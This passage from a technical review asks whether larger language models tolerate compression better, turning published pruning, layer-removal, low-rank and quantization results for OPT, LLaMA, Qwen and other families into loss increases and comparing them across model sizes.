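| 13B | 10.13 | 11.17 | +0.098 | 12,000 | +7.08 |
| 30B | 9.56 | 9.79 | +0.024 | 168 | +2.87 |
| 66B | 9.34 | 9.32 | −0.002 | 4,200 | +6.11 |
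| 175B | 8.35 | 8.21 | −0.017 | 43,000 | +8.55 |

Under SparseGPT, the loss increase shrinks from about 0.3 nats to nothing as models get larger. The 350M and 13B models each do worse than the next smaller one, but the rank correlation between size and loss increase is still −0.93. Pruning slightly improves the 175B model, though this seems to be particular to this test set. Under the stricter 2:4 pattern, which zeroes two of every four consecutive weights so that graphics processors can skip them, the increase falls with each larger model, from 0.32 nats at 2.7B to 0.05 at 175B.

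The table slightly understates the effect of size. Pruning skipped the embeddings, which convert tokens to vectors and hold about a third of the parameters in OPT-125M but almost none in OPT-175B. Pruning therefore removed only about 34% of the smallest model's parameters, yet that model's loss still rose far more than the largest model's.

With magnitude pruning, the trend reverses. The rank correlation between size and loss increase is +0.65, and the pruned 175B model guesses almost uniformly among its roughly 50,000 tokens. Sun and colleagues repeated the test on the six smallest models and got very different perplexities, including about 7,000 for OPT-125M, but their loss increases also grow with size, from about 5.5 nats at 125M to 7.6 at 13B. The reversal therefore looks real, although magnitude pruning ruined the models being compared.

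How much pruning a model tolerates depends on both the model and the method. OPT-175B tolerated about 10% sparsity under magnitude pruning before its perplexity rose much, and about 60% under SparseGPT for a comparable rise. For BLOOM-176B, a multilingual model of almost the same size, the figures were 30% and 50%. The statement "OPT-175B tolerates 60% pruning" is therefore incomplete unless it mentions SparseGPT.

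### The same test in other families

Sun and colleagues also pruned several other families with Wanda. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The perplexities at 50% sparsity convert to the following loss increases.

| Family | Sizes | Loss increase under Wanda, in the same order (nats) |
|---|---|---|
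| OPT | 125M, 350M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B, 13B | 0.34, 0.49, 0.27, 0.14, 0.09, 0.12 |
| BLOOM | 560M, 1.1B, 1.7B, 3B, 7.1B | 0.32, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.18 |
| LLaMA | 7B, 13B, 30B, 65B | 0.25, 0.19, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Llama-2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | 0.23, 0.20, 0.24 |
| Llama 3 | 8B, 70B | 0.47, 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | 0.44, 0.44, 0.23, 0.30 |

The trend is clear in OPT and BLOOM, absent in the first two LLaMA generations and reversed in Llama 3. In Qwen2.5, the two larger models lose less than the two smaller ones, although the 72B model loses more than the 32B. Families also differ widely at similar sizes. Among models with 13 or 14 billion parameters, the increase ranges from 0.12 nats in OPT to 0.44 in Qwen2.5.

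Comparing increases in perplexity points understates how much pruning degrades the larger model relative to the smaller one. Llama 3 8B's perplexity rises from 6.14 to 9.86, and the 70B model's rises from 2.86 to 5.80. The larger model gains fewer points (2.94 versus 3.72), but its loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rises about 50% more than the smaller model's.

The table's entry for unpruned LLaMA-30B needed a correction. Sun and colleagues list a perplexity of 4.77, but *AutoAssumption* (2026) reran the comparison and reports 4.10. The two papers' pruned perplexities agree almost exactly, so the older baseline is probably wrong. Using 4.77 would cut the 30B model's loss increase to 0.09 nats and make it look like the most tolerant model in its family. In the rerun, LLaMA-30B lost more than LLaMA-13B under eleven of the twelve methods other than magnitude pruning, so the lack of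 a trend is not limited to Wanda.

In other families, changing the method does change the order:

- In BLOOM, the steady decline under Wanda disappears under SparseGPT, where the four models from 1.1B to 7.1B all lose between 0.19 and 0.22 nats.
- In Llama 3, magnitude pruning costs the 8B model 3.9 nats and the 70B only 1.3, the opposite of the order under Wanda.
- In Qwen2.5, Yu and colleagues rescaled the surviving weights to restore the spread that pruning had removed, and used a modified score. The 7B model then lost only 0.11 nats, the least of the four sizes, and the 14B lost 0.25, the most.

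These results are mostly from single runs on one test text. Random variation in the calibration sample is unlikely to explain them, at least for Wanda, because the standard deviation across five samples was about 0.01 perplexity points, or 0.002 nats, for the 7B and 13B LLaMA and Llama-2 models.

Larger Llama models have an advantage at higher sparsity. At 60%, Wanda raised the loss of the three Llama-2 models by 0.64, 0.53 and 0.47 nats, from smallest to largest. With a tolerance of 0.40 nats, interpolation puts their inflection points at 54%, 56% and 57% of weights removed. With a tolerance of 0.10 nats, all three models exceed the limit before 50%, a range that Sun and colleagues did not measure for these models.

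*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) extends the comparison of Llama-2 7B and 13B under Wanda to 90% sparsity. The 7B model's loss is higher than the 13B's by 0.15 nats at 50%, 0.25 at 60%, 0.53 at 70% and 0.68 at 80%. Since the gap widens, the smaller model's loss must be rising more at each step. At 90% the 13B model does worse, with a perplexity of about 20,000 compared with about 6,500 for the 7B, but neither model is usable at that sparsity.

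A better pruner removes much of this advantage. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) compares two methods at 65% sparsity: RIA, which doesn't change the remaining weights, and ALPS, which adjusts them and took about 20 times as long on the 7B model. The gap between Llama-2 7B and 13B was 0.58 nats under RIA and 0.19 under ALPS, compared with 0.11 for the unpruned models. Someone who tests only a fast method could therefore overestimate the effect of size, because the gap is partly due to the method's weakness on small models.

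Large models have a more consistent advantage when pruning is judged by accuracy. Sun and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven tasks, without giving the models worked examples. Removing half of the weights reduced accuracy from 60.0% to 54.2% for LLaMA-7B, but only from 67.0% to 66.7% for LLaMA-65B, even though the loss of both models rose by about 0.25 nats. This probably explains why papers that rely on accuracy or perplexity points report a size trend in model families where the loss shows none.

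### Removing whole layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running vector, so a block that barely changes the vector's direction should be easy to remove. They measured the change between the input to layer ℓ and the input to layer ℓ + n as

d = (1/π) × arccos( x⁽ˡ⁾ · x⁽ˡ⁺ⁿ⁾ / (‖x⁽ˡ⁾‖ ‖x⁽ˡ⁺ⁿ⁾‖) )

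where x⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector entering layer ℓ at the last token of a text. The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. A cosine similarity of 0.95 gives about 0.10. To remove n layers, they averaged the distance over many texts, found the block of n layers with the smallest value, deleted it and connected the layers on either side.

They then repaired the join with recovery training, which they call healing. They stored the pruned model in 4 bits and trained small low-rank additions to its weights on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, compared with the 1 to 25 million tokens Sengupta and colleagues used. As they removed more layers, accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, stayed nearly flat at first and then dropped to the level of random guessing.

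| Family | Sizes | Share of layers removed at collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | 45–55% |
| Mistral | 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 2.7B | 25% |
| Qwen | 7B, 14B | 20% |

Gromov and colleagues conclude that larger and deeper models are broadly more robust to pruning, citing Llama-2-13B and 70B. They suggest that the smaller models may have trained for longer relative to their size, leaving less redundancy, or that deep models can spare more layers. However, size has a small effect compared with model family. The Llama-2 models span a tenfold range of sizes, but the share of layers they can lose before performance drops varies by only about ten percentage points. Among models of about 7 billion parameters, that share ranges from 20% in Qwen to at least 45% in Llama-2. Gromov and colleagues place the drop for Llama-2-70B between 40% and 50%, or 32 to 40 of its 80 layers, which is no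 later than for the Llama-2 family as a whole.

These collapse points are for accuracy. Without recovery training, the loss also jumped at roughly the same shares. After recovery training, the loss rose slowly and linearly, even across the range where MMLU accuracy collapsed.

Recovery training can also hide differences between ways of choosing which layers to remove. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that with 25% of layers removed, even random removal was competitive after recovery. With 50% removed, models kept 42.2% of their normalised performance when layers were chosen by measured accuracy, 31.2% when chosen by cosine similarity and 20.5% when chosen at random. Comparing model sizes after light pruning and recovery training may therefore reveal little about how well each model tolerated the pruning itself.

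Some evidence supports the suggestion that deep models have layers to spare. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) measures how much of a model's depth is effectively in use. Across eight models, those with a low effective depth for their number of layers could lose more layers before perplexity rose substantially. The relationship was less robust when tolerance was measured as the share of layers removed, which is what matters for comparing models of different sizes, and eight models are too few to settle the question.

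*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) gives perplexities for a newer family, Gemma 3, at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Removing an eighth of the layers raised the loss by 0.67, 0.53 and 0.48 nats respectively, so the increase was smaller for larger models. Removing a sixteenth raised it by 0.21, 0.35 and 0.22 nats, so the 12B model did worst and the 4B model did about as well as the 27B. The paper's conclusion that larger models stay usable for longer therefore holds when an eighth of the layers are removed, but not when a sixteenth are. Removing a quarter tripled even the 27B model's perplexity, so Gemma 3 looks much less tolerant of pruning than Llama-2 did after recovery training.

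### A fitted law for structured pruning

Sengupta and colleagues tried to capture their structured-pruning results in one formula. Their models were Qwen-2.5 at 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3 at 1, 3 and 8 billion. Their 1,100 experiments count loss and accuracy separately, so there are 550 combinations of model, method, compression level and recovery training. The formula is

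L = L₀^α × (1 + r)^β × (1 + 1/(D + 1))^γ

where L₀ is the loss before compression, r is the share removed and D is the amount of recovery data. For loss, under a pruning method that needs no calibration data, they fitted α = 0.63, β = 1.72 and γ = 1.16, which explained 96% of the variance. Their statement that loss rises quadratically comes from a version without D, in which β is 2.02. In that version, removing half of the model multiplies the predicted loss by 2.3, and removing 90% multiplies it by 3.7.

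The last factor is about 2.23 without recovery training and almost 1 with even the smallest amount tested. The formula therefore predicts a 55% lower loss after recovery, which matches the gain reported in the paper's abstract, but its predictions for 1 million and 25 million tokens are nearly the same. Accuracy improved by only about 14%. Recovery training lowered the loss by about 25% for SliceGPT, a method that uses calibration data and had raised the loss less before recovery.

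The formula is a poor tool for finding an inflection point. It has no flat stretch, so removing the first 5% of a model already raises the predicted loss by about 9%. It also predicts a loss of about 3.5 for an unpruned model with no recovery training whose actual loss is 2.0. The high share of variance explained mostly reflects large differences in loss between 10% and 90% removed, and small errors near the start have little effect on it.

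The paper contradicts itself on the effect of size. The main text states that models above 3 billion parameters can withstand more compression before their loss becomes unrecoverable, while an appendix states that smaller models usually can. The fitted exponents better support the appendix's claim. Sengupta and colleagues define a critical share removed as r = σ^(1/β) − 1, where σ is the tolerated ratio of L to L₀^α. At σ = 1.5, the critical share is 29%, 24% and 19% for the Llama models in order of size, and 27%, 32%, 32%, 29% and 25% for the Qwen models.

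That comparison is also somewhat unfair to the large models. The ratio uses L₀^α rather than L₀, and α falls from 0.67 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.44 in the largest, so the same σ allows different increases in loss at different sizes. The plotted curves are easier to interpret. Models below 1 billion parameters degrade somewhat faster than larger ones, and above that size the slopes are nearly the same.

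### Newer models, before and after recovery training

Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CoCurve*, tested structured pruning on six models from 3 to 70 billion parameters. Their method, also called CoCurve, removes attention heads and groups of feed-forward units. It first removes each unit on its own and records the change in the model's predictions. If two units change the predictions in the same direction, removing both does more harm than their separate scores suggest, and if the changes partly cancel, it does less. The cost of removing unit u, once the set S has gone, is

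½H_uu + λ × Σ H_uv, summed over every v in S

where H_uu measures the harm from u alone, H_uv the overlap between u and v, and λ sets how much the overlaps count. After each removal, CoCurve updates these costs and takes the unit with the lowest cost per parameter saved.

The most complete results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B, whose unpruned perplexities on WikiText-2 are 6.4 and 4.7. The table gives perplexity after pruning with CoCurve, with the loss increase in brackets.

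| Share removed | 8B, pruned | 24B, pruned | 8B, after recovery | 24B, after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.9 (+0.70) | 9.0 (+0.65) | 10.0 (+0.45) | 6.6 (+0.34) |
| 30% | 21.6 (+1.22) | 20.5 (+1.47) | 12.6 (+0.68) | 8.0 (+0.53) |
| 40% | 59.1 (+2.22) | 277.1 (+4.08) | 16.3 (+0.93) | 9.7 (+0.72) |
| 50% | 956.4 (+5.01) | 2,300 (+6.19) | 24.2 (+1.33) | 14.7 (+1.14) |

Before recovery training, the larger model loses more than the smaller one at pruning levels of 30% and above. After one light pass of training on instruction data, it loses less at every level. Allowing recovery training therefore reverses the conclusion about size. Both models exceed 0.10 nats well before 20% pruning, so the table cannot show which one first reaches an inflection point at that tolerance.

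The comparison between the models also depends on the pruning method. At 20% removed, random pruning left the 24B model at a perplexity of 8.7, slightly better than with CoCurve, and the 8B model at 21.2, much worse than with CoCurve. The larger model appears far more tolerant under random pruning (0.62 versus 1.20 nats), but the two are nearly equal under CoCurve. The models also come from different developers, so a difference between them may not be due to size.

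Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct would be a better model to compare with the 8B model. Gong and colleagues pruned it by 10% to 50%, and CoCurve gave a lower perplexity than the competing methods in all 15 comparisons, but these comparisons were between methods, not model sizes. At 50% pruning, the perplexities of the six models ranged from 41.7 to 4,616.9 before recovery training and from 12.6 to 38.0 after it.

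Within the newer Qwen3 family, *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models consistently lose less accuracy. At 20% pruning, average accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points in the 4B model and 1.0 in the 32B. At 50%, it fell by 17.8 and 5.6 points. This effect is large, but it was measured in accuracy. The larger LLaMA models also did better on accuracy at 50% sparsity, even though their loss had risen just as much as that of the smaller models.

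## Testing the claim by low-rank projection

Low-rank compression keeps every input and output of a weight matrix but limits the number of independent directions in which the output can vary. Larger models should tolerate it better if their matrices, or the activations entering them, use a smaller share of the available directions. Larger OPT models do tolerate it better, but larger Llama models mostly do not, at least under light compression.

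### Singular value decomposition and the break-even rank

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes an m × n matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the component of the input along a direction v, multiplies it by a singular value σ and outputs the result along a direction u. The v's are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the u's. The singular values are ordered from largest to smallest. Truncating at rank r keeps the first r pieces, and the squared error, summed over all entries of the matrix, is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values.

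No other matrix of rank r comes closer to W. The outputs of a rank-r matrix all lie in a space of r dimensions. For any given space, the closest such matrix is W projected onto it, which keeps a squared size of

‖Wᵀq₁‖² + … + ‖Wᵀq_r‖²

where the q's are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the space. This sum is largest when the q's are u₁ to u_r, and truncation keeps exactly those directions.

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the size of the attention matrices in LLaMA-7B, has 16.8 million weights. A rank-r factorization replaces it with two factors that together have r(m + n) = 8,192r numbers.

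| Rank kept | Cut in rank | Numbers stored | Change in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0% | 33.6 million | +100% |
| 3,072 | 25% | 25.2 million | +50% |
| 2,048 | 50% | 16.8 million | none |
| 1,638 | 60% | 13.4 million | −20% |
| 1,024 | 75% | 8.4 million | −50% |

The break-even rank is 2,048. Saving 20% of the parameters requires cutting the rank by 60%, so it matters whether a paper's "20%" refers to rank or to parameters.

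### Why the error in the output matters more

SVD minimises the error in a layer's weights, but only the error in the layer's output affects the rest of the model. For example, a hypothetical matrix multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 1. Over the calibration text, the first input has norm 2 and the second has norm 20. Plain SVD at rank 1 drops the smaller multiplier, which gives a weight error of 1 and an output error of 20. Dropping the larger multiplier instead raises the weight error to 3 but reduces the output error to 6.

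Language models have a few input channels with very large values, so this happens often. *ASVD* (Yuan, Shang and colleagues, 2023) therefore scales each column of W by the average absolute value of its input, raised to an adjustable power, before applying SVD, then undoes the scaling in the right-hand factor. It also tests how sensitive each layer is to truncation and gives the more sensitive layers a higher rank.

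Scaling channels separately ignores correlations between them, so the smallest singular value is not always the cheapest to drop. In an example from *SVD-LLM*, dropping a singular value of 0.1 causes an output error of 1.1, while dropping one of 0.9 causes an error of only 0.7. The paper's own method removes this mismatch. It finds a matrix S with SSᵀ = XXᵀ, where X holds the calibration inputs. For any replacement W′,

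‖WX − W′X‖ = ‖(WS − W′S)S⁻¹X‖ = ‖WS − W′S‖

The last step holds because the rows of S⁻¹X are perpendicular unit vectors. The best W′ is therefore the truncated SVD of WS, multiplied by S⁻¹. Each dropped singular value now equals the output error it causes.

Results on LLaMA-7B vary greatly by method. The uncompressed model has a perplexity of 5.68 on WikiText-2. Removing 20% of the parameters raised it to 20,061 with plain SVD, 11.14 with ASVD and 7.94 with SVD-LLM. Even SVD-LLM increased the loss by 0.33 nats, more than Wanda did by deleting half of the model's weights. With 40% of the parameters removed, SVD-LLM increased the loss by 0.84 nats.

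These figures are also optimistic, because the calibration and test text both came from WikiText-2. On C4, a collection of web text, the same 20% compression raised the loss by 0.77 nats. Calibrating on C4 instead reduced that increase to 0.63 nats but raised the increase on WikiText-2 to 0.42.

A layer's output error is still only a proxy for the model's loss, because some errors affect later layers more than other errors do. *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (Harder, Becking and colleagues) starts from SVD-LLM's solution and adjusts it using a signal passed backwards through the model. It reports perplexity more than 18% better than with SVD-LLM's whitening alone when 60% or less of the parameters remain, a difference of about 0.2 nats in loss.

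### The same LLaMA models under two methods

*SVD-LLM* also compresses four sizes of LLaMA by 20%. The table gives perplexity, with the loss increase in brackets. The baselines are the uncompressed perplexities from the pruning comparisons (5.68, 5.09, 4.10 and 3.56), including the corrected figure for the 30B model.

| Method | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SVD | 20,061 (+8.17) | 946 (+5.23) | 54.1 (+2.58) | 11.3 (+1.15) |
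| SVD-LLM | 7.94 (+0.33) | 6.61 (+0.26) | 5.63 (+0.32) | 6.58 (+0.61) |

Under plain SVD, the larger models do far better. Under SVD-LLM, the trend disappears and the largest model degrades the most, ending with a higher perplexity than the 30B model. The plain SVD results alone would strongly support the claim about size, but most of those compressed models are too damaged to use.

### Slicing along principal components

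*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) avoids the break-even problem by shrinking the vector that passes between layers. The method first rotates this vector to align its coordinates with its principal components, the perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The normalisation step between blocks divides a vector by its length, which rotation does not change, so the method can build the rotation into the weight matrices on either side without changing the model's predictions.

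To find the principal components, they run calibration text through the model and compute the eigenvectors of XᵀX, where each row of X is now the vector for one token. They then delete the coordinates with the least variation, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. Each weight matrix is replaced by a single smaller one, so deleting even one coordinate reduces its parameter count. Each block needs its own rotation, so they add a small matrix between blocks, which offsets some of the reduction. Slicing 30% of the coordinates from Llama-2 70B leaves about 51.6 billion parameters, a cut of roughly 25%.

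The table converts their WikiText-2 perplexities to loss increases in nats. The inflection points are interpolated at a tolerance of 0.10 nats, also using their results at 25%.

| Model | 10% sliced | 20% sliced | 30% sliced | Inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 13% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 18% |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 20% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 26% |
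| OPT-13B | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 28% |
| OPT-30B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | above 30% |
| OPT-66B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | above 30% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 12% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 13% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 9% |

The OPT results under low-rank projection are the clearest support so far from any compression method for a later inflection point in larger models. In Llama-2, however, the 70B model reaches the tolerance first. Ashkboos and colleagues write that their method works better as models grow, which is true of Llama-2's perplexities but not of its increase in loss.

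The Llama-2 curves also cross. With half of the coordinates sliced off, loss rises by 1.14 nats in the 7B model, 1.03 in the 13B and 0.98 in the 70B, so the 70B model is now the least affected, but by then perplexity has risen at least 2.7-fold in all three. The 70B model already loses the least accuracy with 30% sliced off. With WikiText-2 as calibration text, average accuracy on five tasks fell by 17.5 percentage points in the 7B model, 16.6 in the 13B and 10.5 in the 70B.

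Numerical precision can also distort a comparison between model sizes. Ashkboos and colleagues repeated the experiment with the eigenvectors computed in 32-bit instead of 64-bit arithmetic. With the same small calibration set, slicing 25% then increased the loss of Llama-2 70B by 0.75 nats instead of 0.39, but that of the 13B model by 0.31 instead of 0.30. Someone who used only 32-bit arithmetic would have concluded that the 70B model was much less tolerant than it is. I would want to rule out a similar problem before relying heavily on SVD-LLM's result for LLaMA-65B.

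### Rank cuts in code models

*LoRD* (Kaushal, Vaidhya and Rish, 2023) measured how loss changes with rank in models that write code. It compressed CodeGen at 350 million, 2, 6 and 16 billion parameters, and StarCoder at 3, 7 and 16 billion. For each layer, it computed the principal components of the layer's outputs on Python code and kept only the leading ones. CodeGen is the better test of the effect of size because all four of its models had extra training on Python, whereas only the largest StarCoder model did.

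For the largest model in each family, a 10% cut in rank raised perplexity by about 1%, and cuts of up to 35% raised it by less than 10%. Kaushal and colleagues write that CodeGen 350M "can only be decomposed to 35% rank reduction" for a similar change in perplexity. Read literally, this is the same limit as for the largest models, so these figures do not show an effect of size. Their curves may well show one, since they also state that perplexity rises much more slowly in larger models as rank falls.

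A 10% rise in perplexity is 0.095 nats, so the largest models reach a tolerance of about 0.10 nats at a rank cut of 35% or somewhat more. That sounds generous until it is converted into parameters. If c is the cut in rank and α is the matrix's shorter side divided by its longer one, the share of parameters saved is

c(1 + α) − α

| Matrix | Break-even cut in rank | Size after a 10% cut | Size after a 35% cut |
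|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 50% | +80% | +30% |
| Query, key and value joined | 25% | +20% | −13% |
| Feed-forward, four times as long as wide | 20% | +12.5% | −19% |

A standard block has four square attention matrices and two feed-forward matrices of this shape. Cutting every rank by 35% saves only 2.5% of the block's weights, or about 13% if the query, key and value matrices share a factor. The 10% cut makes the block larger. So a later inflection point in rank has little practical use if it comes near the break-even point.

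The paper's headline result is a 39.58% cut in rank with less than 1% higher perplexity. The cut applies to the joined query, key and value matrices of CodeGen 16B. By the same conversion, it removes about 19% of the parameters in those matrices and roughly 5% of the parameters in the whole model.

Choosing the right matrices helps considerably. Halving the rank of only the second feed-forward matrix in each block reduced StarCoder from 16 billion to 13.2 billion parameters. Its success rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, fell only from 31.67% to 31.57%. Kaushal and colleagues ran this test only on 16-billion-parameter models, so it doesn't show how smaller ones would respond.

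### A mixed method on Llama 3 and Phi-3

*Large Language Model Compression with Global Rank and Sparsity Optimization* (Zhou, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) combines low-rank compression with pruning. The method splits each weight matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part, then chooses which singular values and individual weights to keep under one parameter budget. For an m × n matrix, each singular value kept adds m + n parameters to the count, and each individual weight adds one. The budget doesn't include the storage for the positions of the sparse weights.

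| Model | 30% removed | 40% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | +0.05 | +0.17 | +0.44 |
| Phi-3 Medium | +0.07 | +0.19 | +0.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.06 | +0.07 | +0.19 |
| Llama 3 70B | +0.10 | +0.27 | +0.51 |

These are again loss increases in nats on WikiText. Llama 3 70B does worse than the 8B model at every level, as it did under Wanda. Phi-3 Medium does slightly worse than the smaller Phi-3 model at first and then better. The Llama comparison calls for some caution because Zhou and colleagues give the uncompressed 8B model a perplexity of 8.56, while Yu and colleagues measured 6.14. But the 70B model again lost less accuracy than the 8B, with a drop of 2.4 percentage points compared with 3.9 at 50% removed.

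### Predicting the damage from the weights

If larger models had lower-rank weights, a tester might be able to predict their tolerance to compression without compressing them. Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, looked for a formula that could do this in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion. Xu compressed attention matrices, feed-forward matrices or both, using plain SVD, two versions of ASVD and a version of SVD-LLM.

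Two of the candidate predictors describe the weights:

- Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. It is 1 if a single direction holds everything and equals the full rank if all directions are equally strong.
- Information density estimates how many bits per weight an efficient lossless code would need, from how unevenly the signs, exponents and fractional digits of the 16-bit weights are distributed. It typically comes to about 10 to 12 bits. It takes no account of where weights sit in the matrix, so it does not measure rank.

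Xu's best predictor of lost accuracy is the share of parameters kept, γ, multiplied by the average stable rank. Xu tested a formula by fitting it to all but one result and predicting the one left out. For ASVD, predictions and results correlated at 0.89 for attention matrices and 0.84 for feed-forward matrices.

Loss was much harder to predict. The best correlation for perplexity across all layer types was 0.093, which is nearly useless, but separate formulas reached 0.62 for attention matrices and 0.74 for feed-forward matrices. An automated formula search that also used the variety of the test prompts reached 0.48 overall.

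Xu explains the success of stable rank with a lower bound: truncating a matrix of stable rank ρ at rank k loses at least 1 − k/ρ of its squared size. The bound is correct, but it is negative when k is larger than ρ, so it gives no information in that range. A matrix can have a low stable rank because of one strong direction and still be hard to compress. For example, a hypothetical 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with one singular value of 10 and 4,095 of 1 has a stable rank of only 42, yet truncating it at rank 1,638 loses 59% of its squared size.

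The formula is also difficult to reconcile with this explanation. Keeping more of a given model should damage it less, so the predicted damage must fall as γ × ρ rises. At the same γ, a model with a higher stable rank should then be damaged less, but the theory predicts more damage.

The results provide little evidence about the effect of size alone. Most combinations of method and layer type have 16 measurements spread over ten models, too few to trace a curve for each size. Xu tried 42 planned formulas and reports 20 more from the automated search, so some high correlations could be due to chance. Xu acknowledges that confidence intervals and comparisons with simpler formulas are missing. Several of the best formulas for plain SVD use stable rank and model size but omit γ. They may partly reflect larger models' higher starting accuracy rather than a greater tolerance to compression.

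### Do larger models have lower-rank weights or activations?

There is little evidence that larger models' weights are lower-rank relative to their size. The best evidence is that plain SVD did much less damage to larger LLaMA models than to smaller ones. But at the same rank, SVD-LLM lowered the 7B model's perplexity from plain SVD's 20,061 to 7.94, so most of the damage came from keeping the wrong directions rather than too few. A bad choice of directions may simply do less damage to larger models. Kaushal and colleagues also cite earlier work on smaller networks, which found that activations are low-rank but weights are not.

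Whether larger models concentrate their activations in a smaller share of directions seems to depend on the model family. The slicing results suggest that larger OPT models do, or at least that the remaining directions matter less to the loss. Llama-2 shows no such trend under light slicing. Ashkboos and colleagues compared the two families at about 7 billion parameters and found that variation was spread more evenly across directions in Llama-2, which fits its lower tolerance. But this comparison covers only one model size, and the variation along a direction is an imperfect guide to its importance. When the researchers used variation to set how much to slice from each layer, perplexity improved in all four OPT models they tested and worsened in all three Llama-2 models.

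I think neither property comes reliably with size. One could test this directly by measuring, for each model in one family, the rank needed to keep 99% of the squared Frobenius norm of the weights W, the activations X and their product WX. Dividing each rank by the largest possible rank makes the results comparable across sizes. If this share fell steadily as models grew, and the loss after truncation fell with it, low rank would be a good explanation for greater tolerance in that family.

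## Testing the claim by quantization

Quantization adds a small error to almost every weight in a matrix, so a model's tolerance depends on how large those errors are and how steeply its loss rises in response. In OPT and BLOOM, larger models usually tolerated low-precision weights better than smaller ones did but low-precision activations worse, so a tester has to measure their effects separately. In the newer Qwen3 family, larger models also tend to tolerate low-precision weights better, though not reliably above about 14 billion parameters.

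### Rounding error and shared scales

The average squared rounding error of Δ²/12, where Δ is the step between levels, assumes that weights are equally likely to fall anywhere between two levels. The error is then uniform from −Δ/2 to Δ/2, and the mean square of a uniform value between −a and a is a²/3. The typical (root-mean-square) error is about 0.29Δ. With b bits, the step for a group of weights is

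Δ = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2ᵇ − 1)

The smallest and largest weights in a group set the rounding step for all the others. In the made-up group below, the last weight is 0.110 in the first two columns of rounded values and 0.950 in the other two.

| Original weight | 4 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits, large value | 3 bits, large value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.100 | −0.100 | −0.100 | −0.100 | −0.100 |
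| −0.083 | −0.086 | −0.070 | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| −0.046 | −0.044 | −0.040 | −0.030 | −0.100 |
| −0.015 | −0.016 | −0.010 | −0.030 | 0.050 |
| 0.004 | −0.002 | −0.010 | −0.030 | 0.050 |
| 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| 0.110 or 0.950 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Step | 0.014 | 0.030 | 0.070 | 0.150 |
| Typical error, first seven | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.038 |

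The large value makes the step five times as wide. The other seven weights then have a larger error at 4 bits than they had at 3 bits without the large value, and at 3 bits they round to only two levels. Restoring the step to 0.014 would take 76 levels, which requires 7 bits.

Giving each small group of weights its own scale confines this damage to one group but requires storing more scales. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) report in *GPTQ* that this adds about 0.15 bits per weight for groups of 128. When they stored OPT-175B in 2 bits, its loss rose by 0.14 nats with groups of 128 and by 0.07 nats with groups of 32, but the smaller groups brought the total to about 2.6 bits per weight. A comparison of model sizes "at 2 bits" therefore has to use the same group size for every model.

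### GPTQ on OPT and BLOOM

GPTQ, also called OPTQ, works much like SparseGPT but rounds weights instead of deleting them. After rounding each weight, it adjusts the remaining weights using the same formula, with the rounding error in place of the deleted weight.

Suppose two inputs are almost always equal, both have a weight of 0.33, and the quantization levels are multiples of 0.2. Rounding each weight to the nearest level gives 0.4 twice, for a combined weight of 0.80 instead of 0.66. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.4, lowers the second to 0.26 to compensate, and then rounds that to 0.2. The combined weight is now 0.60, so the error is 0.06 instead of 0.14.

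*The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) proved that GPTQ, run in reverse order, is identical to Babai's nearest plane algorithm, a 1986 method for finding a nearby point in a lattice. The equivalence guarantees a limit on each layer's output error if no weight falls outside the quantization grid.

Frantar and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on 128 passages of web text and used one scale per matrix row. Their WikiText-2 perplexities for OPT give the following loss increases, in nats. "Plain rounding" rounds each weight to the nearest level without compensating for the error.

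| OPT size | GPTQ, 4 bits | GPTQ, 3 bits | Plain rounding, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 350M | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 1.3B | 0.06 | 0.36 | 1.19 |
| 2.7B | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
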